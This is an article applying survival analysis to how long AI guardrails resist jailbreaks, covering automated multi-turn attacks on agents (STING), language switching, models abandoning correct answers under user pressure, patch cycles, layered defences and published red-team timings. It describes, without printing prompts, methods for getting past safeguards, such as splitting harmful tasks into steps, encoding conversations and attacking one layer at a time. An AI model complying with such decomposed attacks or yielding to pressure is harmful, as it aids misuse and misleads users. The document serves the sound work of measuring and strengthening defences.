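A guardrail that slows each discovery would fit the stretched version better, while one that randomly blocks half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would fit the halved hazard.

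These models usually require choosing a curve. A common choice is the Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k), whose hazard rises over time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The Weibull curve is a special case because stretching time by a factor of a also multiplies the hazard by a constant, a^(−k), so a Weibull model with fixed factors also has proportional hazards.

### The restricted mean

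The restricted mean is the average lifetime when anything that lasts beyond a chosen limit is counted as ending at that limit. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the limit. The averages calculated earlier for A and B, 5.5 and 10 attempts, are restricted means with a limit of ten attempts. The difference of 4.5 attempts is meaningful however the hazards change from attempt to attempt.

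In *Restricted mean survival time*, Royston and Parmar (2013) propose this measure for medical trials because it does not need proportional hazards. They reanalysed four cancer trials and found that it mostly agreed with the log-rank test. The main exception was a trial in which the treatment's benefit seemed to fade, where the log-rank test gave a p-value of 0.03 and the restricted mean gave 0.08.

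The drawback is that the choice of limit can change which guardrail looks better. Suppose B fails on its remaining 50 requests at the eleventh attempt, while A never fails again. With a limit of 30 attempts, the restricted mean is 15.5 for A and 10.5 for B, so A now looks better. Royston and Parmar warn that researchers may be tempted to pick the limit that gives the most significant result. Setting the limit before the test, based on how many attempts a realistic attacker could make, removes that temptation.

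### Ten strategies against five models

*Helpful to a Fault* applies these methods to AI agents, using an automated attacker called STING. STING tried to get the agents to carry out 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set. Each task came in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without the names of the software tools the agent could use, for a total of 176 cases.

For each case, one model wrote up to ten strategies, each of which divided the task into steps. A second model then tried each strategy in a conversation of up to ten turns, adapting when the agent refused. Time was measured in strategies, and the event was the first strategy in which the agent completed every step. Cases that survived all ten were censored. Since no case was censored earlier, the Kaplan-Meier curve is the share of cases still unbroken after each strategy.

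The study plots the remaining share, D(s) = 1 − S(s), as a "discovery curve". It also scores harm from 0 to 100, based on how many of a task's checks the agent's actions satisfied. The English results below are averaged over the versions with and without tool names.

| Model | Cases broken by strategy ten | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 51 |
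| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 32 |

The five models ranked in the same order regardless of the number of strategies, so the curves add little to the ordinary success rate for ranking them. Qwen3-Next may have been at a disadvantage because the attacker and the judges were also copies of Qwen3-Next.

To summarise each curve, the researchers add up D(s) from strategy 1 to strategy 10. Suppose two models both break on half of the cases by strategy 10. If every break comes at the first strategy, the sum is 10 × 0.5 = 5.0. If every break comes at the tenth, the sum is 0.5. Guardrails A and B would get these scores. A higher score means earlier or more frequent breaks, the opposite of a higher restricted mean lifetime.

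The work involved in a strategy varies, from a few turns to ten. The quality of the strategies also affects the results. With up to five strategies per case, Qwen3-Next's average harm score over three languages fell from 69.7 to 58.8 when the researchers replaced the model that wrote the strategies with a weaker one. Replacing the attacker and the judges with a smaller model made little difference.

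### Hazard ratios by language

The study also ran the attacks in six other languages, using the same English plans. It fitted a Cox model with a separate baseline hazard for each task, so languages are compared on the same task. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for each language's hazard ratio relative to English. A ratio above 1 means the AI model broke more easily than in English.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
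|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.73 to 1.38 | 0.84 to 1.29 |
| French | 0.95 to 1.44 | 0.84 to 1.53 | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73 to 1.16 | 0.83 to 1.65 | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.95 | 0.94 to 1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80 to 1.35 | 0.79 to 1.47 | 1.18 to 2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 | 0.87 to 1.69 | 0.72 to 1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, compared with about one expected by chance if language made no difference. Under a stricter standard that limits the risk of any false positive among the 18 to 5%, only Telugu on Qwen3-Next and Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash remain significant. Their effects are in opposite directions, which supports the study's conclusion that languages with little training text do not consistently make agents easier to misuse.

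Qwen3-Next was willing to help in Telugu but less competent, so the Telugu result does not show that its guardrails are stronger in that language. The researchers read the conversations and found that the agent often used its tools badly in Telugu and Hindi. When this happened, its actions did not fulfil the request and did not count as a break. Its harm score was slightly higher in Telugu (74.1) than in English (72.6).

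The hazard ratio also overstates the difference at the end of the test. The middle of the Telugu interval is about 0.57. In English, 14.8% of cases were unbroken after ten strategies, so a ratio of 0.57 predicts that 0.148^0.57, or 34%, would be unbroken in Telugu. The actual figure was 20%. Differences between tasks could explain the gap. A task with a hazard of 0.5 per strategy has a 99.9% chance of breaking within ten strategies, and multiplying its hazard by 0.57 only reduces that chance to 96.5%.

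Attackers can also try several languages. GPT-5.1 broke on 44% of cases in English but on 77% in at least one of the seven languages. *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an article from EPFL, the university behind the study, describes this as switching languages during an attack. But the 77% combines seven separate runs, so each case faced up to 70 strategies instead of ten. Some of the increase may come from the extra attempts, which the researchers could check by running 70 strategies in English.

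### Ties and related cases

The Cox model was designed for continuous time, in which no two breaks happen at the same moment. In STING, about 150 English breaks of Qwen3-Next fall on only ten possible times, so many are tied. The log-rank test handles ties by counting all the breaks at each time together, but the Cox model's result depends on how the software treats them. For guardrails A and B, a common shortcut called Breslow's approximation gives a hazard ratio of 1.41. An exact method for separate attempts gives 1.64, though this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities. When many cases break at once, a study should report which method it used.

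The 176 cases are not independent, because they are four versions each of 44 tasks. The study's confidence intervals for the discovery curves treat them as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow if versions of the same task tend to break together. If they always did, the test would be only as informative as 44 cases, and the intervals should be twice as wide.

This matters for models that are close in the ranking, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which differ by about 15 percentage points. The margin of error is about 10 points if all 176 cases are independent and 20 points if there are effectively only 44. The actual margin is somewhere in between, because the versions of a task did not always break together. GPT-5.1, for example, broke on 50% of cases without tool names and 39% of cases with them. Comparing the models task by task would probably narrow the margin, since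 both faced the same tasks. Researchers can account for the dependence between versions by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole tasks, with all four versions of each, and measuring how much the result varies.

### A safety prompt and two filters

The STING paper also tested added defences, with up to five strategies per case. In English, a safety prompt (a standing instruction to refuse when a conversation reveals a harmful plan) lowered the harm score by 38.9% on Qwen3-Next, from about 68 to 41, and by 41.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 13.8% on GPT-5.1. It also lowered Qwen3-Next's score on harmless tasks by 5.7%.

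Llama Prompt Guard 2, a jailbreak filter from Meta, reduced Qwen3-Next's harm score by 3.8% in English and by less in every other language. It checks for signs of trickery, but STING's requests look mostly ordinary when read one at a time. Llama Guard, a misuse classifier that can read the whole conversation, rejected 47.2% of harmless requests in a preliminary check, so the researchers left it out of the main test and did not measure how much harm it prevents.

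These percentages are changes in harm score, not in survival time. A score can fall because breaks come later, because fewer cases break, or because the agent completes less of each task. It can even be lower when more cases break. A version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before answering had a lower harm score in English than the ordinary version (65.2 against 72.8), but slightly more of its cases broke (87.5% against 85.2%). Survival curves with and without the safety prompt would show whether the prompt delays attackers, and by how many strategies.

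### Conversations that end in a wrong answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used survival analysis on a larger scale in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, with 36,951 conversation turns from nine models. Each conversation began with an exam-style question that the model answered correctly. The user then challenged the answer up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to be an expert who disagreed. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations that stayed correct for all eight rounds were censored.

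The team compared Cox models, accelerated failure time models and a random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They scored each method on how often it correctly predicted which of two conversations would fail first (guessing scores 0.5) and on its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities (lower is better).

| Method | Ranking score | Brier score |
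|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 to 0.868 | 0.343 to 0.344 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.869 to 0.874 | 0.175 to 0.187 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

Li and colleagues attribute the Cox models' poor Brier scores to non-proportional hazards, which they found in their tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method with the best Brier score used a Weibull curve, which also has proportional hazards. The Cox models also scored worse than 0.25, the score from always predicting 50%, even though they ranked conversations almost as well as the other methods.

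A more likely cause is that the methods received different information. The Cox models used measurements from each turn, while the accelerated failure time models used summaries of whole conversations, which can reveal how long a conversation lasted. One of the accelerated failure time models has a Brier score of 0.000 for the eighth round, which would mean it predicted perfectly which conversations would survive, so its scores are probably inflated.

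The same problem affects the study's most surprising result, which concerns "drift", or how much the meaning of the user's messages changed. A sudden change from one message to the next raised the risk of a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, it multiplied the hazard by about 4.7 in the Cox model and cut the expected time to a wrong answer to about 15% of its baseline in the accelerated failure time model. But drift added up over the whole conversation appeared to protect the models, lengthening survival times by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

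But longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift. If every new message adds 0.3, a conversation that fails in the second round has a total of 0.3 and one that lasts all eight rounds has 2.1. The total would then predict survival even if drift had no effect. The Cox model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same round, and it also shows a protective effect of accumulated drift, so the finding may not be entirely false. But it is hard to reconcile with another of the study's results, which describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds against at least 7.8 for low-risk ones.

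The user's messages came from eight fixed templates, so the sudden changes may partly reflect which template came next. For instance, suggesting a specific wrong answer could be more persuasive than asking whether the model is sure.

The team also turned one of its models into a warning system. After each round t, the system estimates the chance of a failure within the next two rounds, 1 − S(t+2)/S(t), and raises an alert if that chance is too high. On 140 test conversations, it warned of 76% of failures in advance and raised false alarms in 19% of the conversations that survived. A developer could use the same formula to watch for jailbreaks if the underlying model used only information available at the time.

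The questions were harmless, so no guardrail was involved and a wrong answer under pressure was not a jailbreak. A model that gives in when a user insists its chemistry answer is wrong might also be easier to talk out of a refusal, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Even if it is easier to persuade, a separate classifier could still block the harmful answer.

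## Competing risks, patches and repeated breaks

In a laboratory test, a guardrail either breaks or is still intact when the testers stop. In a commercial product, a guardrail can also disappear before anyone breaks it, if the developer retires the model or installs a new classifier. If attackers do break it, the developer may repair it, and attackers may then break it again.

### What can end an attack before a break

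A developer may retire a model for good, withdraw it for a while, or replace its guardrail. The developer may also ban an attacker's account, or the attacker may give up. Any of these is a competing event if it makes the break being studied impossible, and a censoring event if it only keeps us from observing a break that could still have happened. The same event can be either, depending on the research question.

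| What happens | Will this guardrail be broken in service? | Will this attacker succeed? | How long would the guardrail last under continued attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model retired or withdrawn | Competing event | Competing event | Censoring |
| Guardrail replaced | Competing event | The attack continues on the new version | Censoring |
| Attacker banned | Other attackers continue | Competing event | Censoring for that attacker |
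| Attacker gives up | Other attackers continue | Competing event | Censoring for that attacker |
| Study ends | Censoring | Censoring | Censoring |

Some of these endings are temporary. A banned attacker may open another account, and a withdrawn model may come back with the same guardrail. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, so the withdrawal was final for its original guardrail.

### The chance that a break actually happens

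When there are several possible endings, each has its own cause-specific hazard. For a break, this is the rate of breaks among guardrails that are still intact and in service. The hazard of retirement is calculated from the same group.

The cumulative incidence of a break, F(t), is the probability that a break has actually happened by time t. To break on a given day, a guardrail must first have escaped both a break and retirement until then. So

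F(t) = the sum, over all times u up to t, of S(u) × h(u),

where S(u) is the chance that neither event has happened before u, and h(u) is the break hazard at u. On a continuous clock, the sum becomes an integral. If the break hazard λ and the retirement hazard μ are both constant, the result is

F(t) = λ / (λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t)).

The fraction is the share of endings that are breaks, and the part in brackets is the chance that either ending has happened by time t.

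Suppose a guardrail has a break hazard of 0.02 a day and its model has a retirement hazard of 0.01 a day. The chance that either a break or retirement has happened by day 90 is 1 − e^(−2.7), or 93%. A break comes first in two-thirds of those cases, so the chance of a break by day 90 is 62%. If we treat retirement as censoring instead, we use only the break hazard, and the chance of a break by day 90 becomes 1 − e^(−1.8), or 83%.

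| State after 90 days | Retirement hazard 0.01 | Retirement hazard 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 62% | 33% |
| Retired before any break | 31% | 66% |
| Intact and in service | 7% | 0.5% |
| Broken, with retirement treated as censoring | 83% | 83% |

In the right-hand column, the developer retires models four times as fast. The chance of a break falls from 62% to 33% because the guardrail has less time to fail, even though it is no stronger.

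The same calculation works on test data. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, a medical review, describes it as two steps: find the chance of having escaped every type of event, then the chance of the event of interest. Suppose that, in the earlier test of eight guardrails, the tests that ended after 3 and 8 hours ended because the developer retired the models.

| Hour | What happens | In service just before | Chance of getting this far | Added chance of a break | F |
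|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One break | 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 × 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | One retirement | 7 | 0.875 | | 0.125 |
| 5 | Two breaks | 6 | 0.750 | 0.750 × 2/6 = 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 8 | One retirement | 4 | 0.500 | | 0.375 |
| 9 | One break | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 × 1/3 = 0.125 | 0.500 |

The cumulative incidence at 12 hours is 50%, which is four breaks out of eight. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 61%, because it is calculated as if the two guardrails whose tests ended early could still have broken later.

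### Which figure to use

Medical researchers often call the higher figure wrong. *Analyses of cancer incidence and other morbidities in neutron irradiated B6CF1 mice*, for example, describes the Kaplan-Meier method as biased upward when competing risks are present. That criticism is correct when the figure is used to predict what will happen. A developer estimating what share of its current guardrails will need emergency repairs in the next 90 days should expect 62%.

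A developer that wants to know how well the guardrail resists attack should use the hazard of 0.02 a day, or the 83% that follows from it, because neither figure improves when the company retires models faster. Both figures depend on an assumption about what would have happened to the retired models.

The 83% also describes real events if the developer replaces each retired model at once with a new one whose guardrail is equally strong and faces the same attacks. The product as a whole then has a constant break hazard of 0.02 per day, and the chance of at least one break within 90 days is 83%, however often the versions change. Frequent replacement helps only if it makes attackers lose some of their progress. The attacker in the earlier example, who needs 50 hours to learn how a guardrail reacts, would never break one that changed every 40 hours if nothing learned from one version worked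 on the next.

### The Fine-Gray model

A Cox model that treats retirements as censored compares only break hazards, but a guardrail with a higher break hazard can still have a lower chance of ever breaking. A guardrail with a break hazard of 0.03 per day and a retirement hazard of 0.06 per day has a 33% chance of breaking within 90 days, compared with 62% for one that has a lower break hazard but stays in service longer. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* explains that this mismatch led the statisticians Fine and Gray to develop a model of the cumulative incidence directly.

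Their model uses the subdistribution hazard, which is the rate of new breaks among all guardrails that have not broken, including those on retired models:

subdistribution hazard = (slope of F at t) / (1 − F(t)).

A retired model can no longer suffer a break, yet it stays in the calculation for good. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* describes this as giving such a case an infinite time to the main event. The model then assumes that a factor multiplies the subdistribution hazard by a constant r, which leads to

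1 − F_new(t) = (1 − F_old(t))^r.

If the old guardrail has a 62% chance of a break within 90 days and r is 0.5, the new one's chance is 1 − 0.38^0.5, or about 38%. A planner can use that number without a separate model of retirement.

The subdistribution hazard ratio is a poor measure of strength, however. In the example with two retirement hazards, the guardrails are identical and the ratio of their break hazards is always 1. The ratio of their subdistribution hazards starts at 1 but falls to about 0.04 by day 90, because so many of the quickly retired models are still counted as at risk. A study that fitted a single Fine-Gray ratio to such data would make the guardrail on the short-lived model look far more robust. Gray's test, which compares cumulative incidence between groups, would have the same problem. A log-rank test that treats retirements as censored is better for comparing strength,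 because it compares the break hazards.

### When a withdrawal is itself a warning

If we treat retirement as censoring, we assume that retired models would have broken at the same rate as those that stayed in service. This is plausible if the developer fixed the retirement date a year in advance. It is much less plausible if the developer withdrew the model because a break seemed near, or because someone had just reported a partial one. Statisticians call the second case informative censoring, because the retirement is evidence about when the model would have broken.

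Censoring can also be informative when attackers are banned or give up. Developers ban accounts that look suspicious, and the most persistent attackers probably send the most suspicious traffic. If a study censors attackers when they are banned, it loses those most likely to succeed and underestimates the hazard. Censoring attackers who give up makes it overestimate the hazard, as with the testers who stop because a guardrail seems unbeatable.

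The data alone can't show whether censoring is informative. Take 100 models with the hazards of 0.02 and 0.01. After 90 days, about 62 have broken, 31 have been retired and 7 are still intact. Three different histories fit this record:

| What the 31 retired models would have done by day 90 | Share that would have broken |
|---|---|
| None would have broken | 62% |
| They would have broken at the same rate as the others (21 of 31) | 83% |
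| All would have broken | 93% |

The record for each model contains only the first event, so it looks the same in all three cases. Data on 10,000 models would make the 62 and the 31 more precise, but it wouldn't show what would have happened to the retired models if they had stayed in use.

The first and last rows are bounds that hold regardless of why models were retired. The gap between them is the share of models retired before a break. With a retirement hazard of 0.04, the bounds are 33% and 99.5%, so the record gives almost no information about how the guardrail would have fared if its model had stayed in service.

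Developers can narrow the bounds by recording why each model left service. Suppose four-fifths of the retirements, or 0.008 a day, followed a fixed schedule, and the other 0.002 a day might have been responses to danger. If we treat the scheduled retirements as ordinary censoring and apply the bounds only to the others, the range shrinks from 62–93% to 78–86%. Developers could also keep paying testers to attack the guardrails of withdrawn models in private, which would replace some of the guesswork with observations.

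### Broken, patched and broken again

A survival curve tracks a guardrail only until its first break, but a guardrail on a live product usually stays in use afterward. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that when a company closes one loophole, another opens, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026).

A simple model of this has three states. The guardrail starts intact, attackers break it, and the developer patches it. If the patch restores the original strength, "patched" is the same as "intact" and the cycle starts again. In the long run,

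share of time intact = mean time to a break / (mean time to a break + mean time to a patch).

If a guardrail takes an average of 30 days to break and 3 days to patch, it is unbroken for 30/33, or 91%, of the time. If the hazard is constant, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 90 days without a break. The 91% figure also doesn't show how the broken days are arranged. A guardrail that breaks a tenth as often and takes ten times as long to patch has the same share of unbroken time, but its broken days come in fewer, longer stretches.

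| | 30 days to a break, 3 to a patch | 300 days to a break, 30 to a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time intact | 91% | 91% |
| Breaks per year | 11 | 1.1 |
| Chance of 90 days without a break | 5% | 74% |
| Breaks per year that stay open for over 10 days | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The last row assumes that patch times are exponentially distributed, as lifetimes are under a constant hazard. An attacker who needs one dangerous answer would prefer the guardrail on the left, which offers ten times as many openings, but an attacker whose project takes ten days would do better with the one on the right.

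The time to a patch should start when an attacker first succeeds, though developers can usually count only from the first report. If attackers keep each jailbreak secret for 20 days before anyone reports it, the guardrail stays broken for 23 days per cycle instead of 3, and the share of time it is intact drops from 91% to 57%.

A guardrail is also intact only when no technique works against it. Suppose ten weaknesses open and close in this way, independently of one another, and each is closed 91% of the time. All ten are then closed at once only 39% of the time.

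Some downtime is not caused by attackers. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for conversations about biological weapons were switched off for eleven months on platforms that its contractors used. That is as long as about 110 three-day patches, although only contractors could have exploited it. A record of breaks would not include this gap, because contractors didn't need a jailbreak while the filters were off.

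### Whether a patched guardrail is a new subject

A patch can be anything from one blocked phrase to a complete redesign. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of each. Government testers got past early classifiers by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them, and Anthropic restructured the whole system to remove the underlying type of weakness.

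The guardrail can reasonably be treated as the same subject with a second lifetime after the small repair, but it is closer to a new subject after the redesign. The testers were the same people, though, and they had seen the system's documentation and the classifiers' scores. One of their automated tools developed an effective universal jailbreak from a weaker one. Even a redesigned guardrail therefore faces attackers who have made more progress than those who attacked the first version.

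Treating every version of a guardrail as an independent new subject can hide a trend in how long versions last. Suppose a guardrail lasts 60 days, then 30 days after its first patch and 15 after its second. The average is 35 days, but the next version will probably not last that long if the trend continues. Versions could also last longer after each patch, if each patch removes one of a small number of weaknesses.

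Researchers can allow for both by restarting the clock at each patch and recording which break in the series comes next. A Cox model can then use a separate baseline hazard for first, second and third breaks, as the STING study did for each task. Breaks of the same product are still correlated, so a study of five products with four breaks each provides much less information than a study of 20 unrelated products.

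A patch may also be incomplete. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent chance of up to 1% of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the classifier instead failed only on a few particular requests, most attackers would get nothing by repeating theirs. "Patched" therefore needs a definition as precise as that of a break, including the number of retries.

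### How long patches take

Developers publish few patch times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) promises to reproduce, mitigate and retest reported jailbreaks, but sets no deadline for doing so. Fable 5's new classifier came 20 days after Amazon's report to officials, though the model was offline for most of that time.

Older cases mainly show how long it takes to report a jailbreak. According to SC Media, the researcher David Kuszmar discovered one in ChatGPT in November 2024, failed to reach OpenAI directly, and eventually went through the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of security flaws. The center published its notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), on 30 January 2025. That was 61 to 90 days after the discovery, but this interval measures the time to publication rather than to a patch. In *from safety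 research prompt to cross model universal*, a researcher who tried to warn several companies about one jailbreak complains that reporting procedures still differ widely and that some companies have none.

A December 2026 report suggests that some weaknesses last much longer. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher had described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked both as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market launch, he retried one and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. Kuszmar (2026) gave the July account in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, written for IEEE Spectrum.

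The technique is older than the article, so the apparent patch time of about five months may be too short. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits Kuszmar with the same jailbreak, known as Inception, and says the center notified Anthropic on 6 March 2025. The weakness was therefore up to 21 months old when he tried it again. The evidence that it survived is Kuszmar's own account, which covers only this technique because he is not reported to have retried the other.

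The record also doesn't show what happened in between. The center wrote in its notice that affected companies had changed their services, but it listed the status of six of the seven, including Anthropic, as unknown. If Anthropic never fixed the weakness, this is one break whose patch time is censored at up to 21 months. If Anthropic fixed it and it returned in a later Claude model, there were two breaks, each with a shorter patch time. Testing every new model against old jailbreaks would distinguish these cases. The center considered the jailbreak low severity on its own, so neither case is much evidence about the classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

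Unfinished patches belong in the average patch time for the same reason that unbroken guardrails belong in the average survival time. Suppose a developer patches three jailbreaks after 2, 3 and 4 days, and a fourth is still open after 600 days. The completed patches took 3 days on average. If the patch rate is constant, the estimated average for all four is the total of 609 open days divided by the three completed patches, or 203 days. Neither figure is reliable with so few cases.

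### Layers that must all fail

A guardrail's life ends as soon as any one of the competing events happens. Similarly, if a product has several separate entrances, such as an app and a programming interface with different filters, an attacker only needs to get through the weakest. But if an attack has to get past both refusal training and a classifier, a break requires both to fail.

Suppose two guardrails each have a constant hazard of 0.02 per day, fail independently, and stay open once they fail.

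| Arrangement | Mean time to a break | Chance of surviving 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | 50 days | 17% |
| Two entrances, either of which is enough | 25 days | 3% |
| Two layers, both of which must fail | 75 days | 30% |

The hazards of two entrances add up because the guardrail breaks when either one fails. Two layers must both fail before it breaks, so analysing their failures as competing risks would give a mean lifetime of 25 days instead of 75.

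The second layer adds only 25 days here because the attacker can work on both layers at once and keep any progress. This result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of getting past each layer, independently. An attacker who has to beat both with the same attempt needs 10,000 attempts on average. The average falls to about 200 if the attacker can practise on the first layer alone, then on the second, and combine the results.

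Expert testers can often work on one defence at a time. Anthropic gave government teams versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. This finds weaknesses faster, but an outsider would need a different amount of time. An outsider may still learn which layer blocked a request, for example from the wording of the refusal.

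Layers can also share a weakness. If the same disguise fools both the model and the classifier, they fail together and the mean lifetime in the example drops back to 50 days. Testing each layer separately can't detect this. OpenAI notes that its jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 attacks the model without the classifiers that protect it in production, so the result measures only the model's own defenses.

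Quick patches make layers far more effective. If two layers are each open 9% of the time, independently of each other, both are open at once less than 1% of the time. This requires the developer to notice and repair a failed layer even while the other is still blocking the attack. A developer that responds only to complete jailbreaks will leave the first layer open until the second one fails.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, so they may act only after an attacker has already obtained an answer. They can't delay the first break, but they can stop a project that needs several breaks. If a harmful project takes five steps and the developer has a 20% chance of detecting and banning the attacker at each, the attacker finishes 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the time. An attacker who can return under a new name and resume the project will finish more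 often.

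## What timed expert red-teaming shows

Some developers let outside experts attack a guardrail before launch, and some of these tests have a published time to the first universal jailbreak. Most of the times come from the UK AI Security Institute. Unlike the bug bounties that ended without a break, these tests measured how long the guardrail lasted. But there are only a handful of published times, and the test conditions differed.

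### The published times

In the Institute's best-known comparison, experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system and over seven hours in another released six months later. Each timing ended when a single attack got the model to comply with a large share of the harmful requests. The experts used an already public weakness to break the older system but needed a new technique for the newer one. The Institute points out that compliance alone doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

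Davies, who calls time "a pretty rough metric", gave more timings from the same team. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. In its own charts of these contrasts, the Institute used a stricter definition of a jailbreak, which also required answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without guardrails.

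Attackers also broke open-weight models quickly, but no faster than they broke closed models from less careful companies or closed models on less protected subjects. The factor of 15 between open and closed models therefore applies only to well-defended closed models.

For cybersecurity, the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long conversations where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the guardrails several times, but the Institute couldn't check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration fault. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version that OpenAI changed before launch. Other outside testers had also found severe cybersecurity jailbreaks, and the launch version blocked all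 of those that OpenAI had verified, though this shows only that OpenAI had fixed those particular weaknesses.

The Institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the guardrails after each one. The testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's skill on public hacking benchmarks. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' live verdicts. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by launch, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

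| System | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak | Technique | Testers' access | Did the guardrail change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older of the pair | Biology | 10 minutes | Already public | Not reported | Not reported |
| Newer of the pair | Biology | Over 7 hours | New | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | Developed in the test | Not reported | Yes, after the break |
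| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round | Developed in the test | Monitor's reasoning, policies, live verdicts | Yes, between rounds |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | Only partial success after about two days | Adapted from earlier methods | Final guardrails before launch | No change reported |

The table doesn't show whether GPT-5.5's guardrails were weaker than those of the newer system in the Institute's pair, because the tests covered different subjects and the attackers had changed. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. The team spends much of its time looking for new ones, and the recorded times don't include that preparation. A six-hour attack in 2026 may therefore be stronger than a seven-hour attack a year earlier.

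Privileged access probably shortens the times, since the GPT-5.6 testers could see which check was triggered and why. The same model withstood every attack on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Access may explain some of the difference, but so may skill, methods and the choice of requests.

Fixing one attack is also weak evidence that the guardrails will stop the next. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best one, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises, when nothing blocked it. It completed 10.0% with the early guardrails and none after OpenAI strengthened them. The Institute's testers still got past the guardrails in every round.

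### Newer models

Four private red-teaming companies attacked GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September 2026, and none found a jailbreak that met the criteria in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This may be a clear improvement on GPT-5.6, but the test changed as well as the model.

For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak passed the first screening if it produced prohibited output on several examples. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assessed how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocked and then whether the model kept its skill at writing exploits. The companies testing GPT-6 Astra learned which stage of the guardrails had blocked a request, but OpenAI doesn't list the monitor's reasoning among what they could see. OpenAI's own testers, who had more access, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

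OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the four companies worked, so their result can't be included in a survival curve, even as a censored observation. OpenAI does report using about 200,000 GPU-hours for part of its own automated search. That is less than for GPT-5.6, but the total leaves out the computing that the attacking models used, and those models had become more efficient.

The same system card includes a chart that is close to a survival curve. Automated attackers conversed with the model, adapting as they went, and OpenAI plotted how often the model stayed safe through all of *n* attempts, which is S(*n*) with attempts in place of time. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models, though OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that protect the product.

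GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, took five hours to break into a simulated company network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The Institute (AISI) had switched off the cybersecurity guardrails for this experiment, as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states. The result therefore shows how much damage a jailbreak could do, but not how long an attacker would need to achieve one.

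### How little one timing supports

Suppose that break times are exponential, meaning the hazard is constant, and that the mean is m hours. A single break at 7 hours is compatible with any m that doesn't make 7 hours surprisingly late or surprisingly early. To get a 95% interval, we allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side:

e^(−7/m) = 0.025, so m = 7 / 3.69 = 1.9 hours;

1 − e^(−7/m) = 0.025, so m = 7 / 0.0253 = 276 hours.

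The mean could therefore be from about 2 to 276 hours. If the mean were 276 hours, an expert would usually need weeks of full-time work, but about one test in 40 would still end within seven hours. The same calculation for the 10-minute break gives a mean between 2.7 minutes and 6.6 hours.

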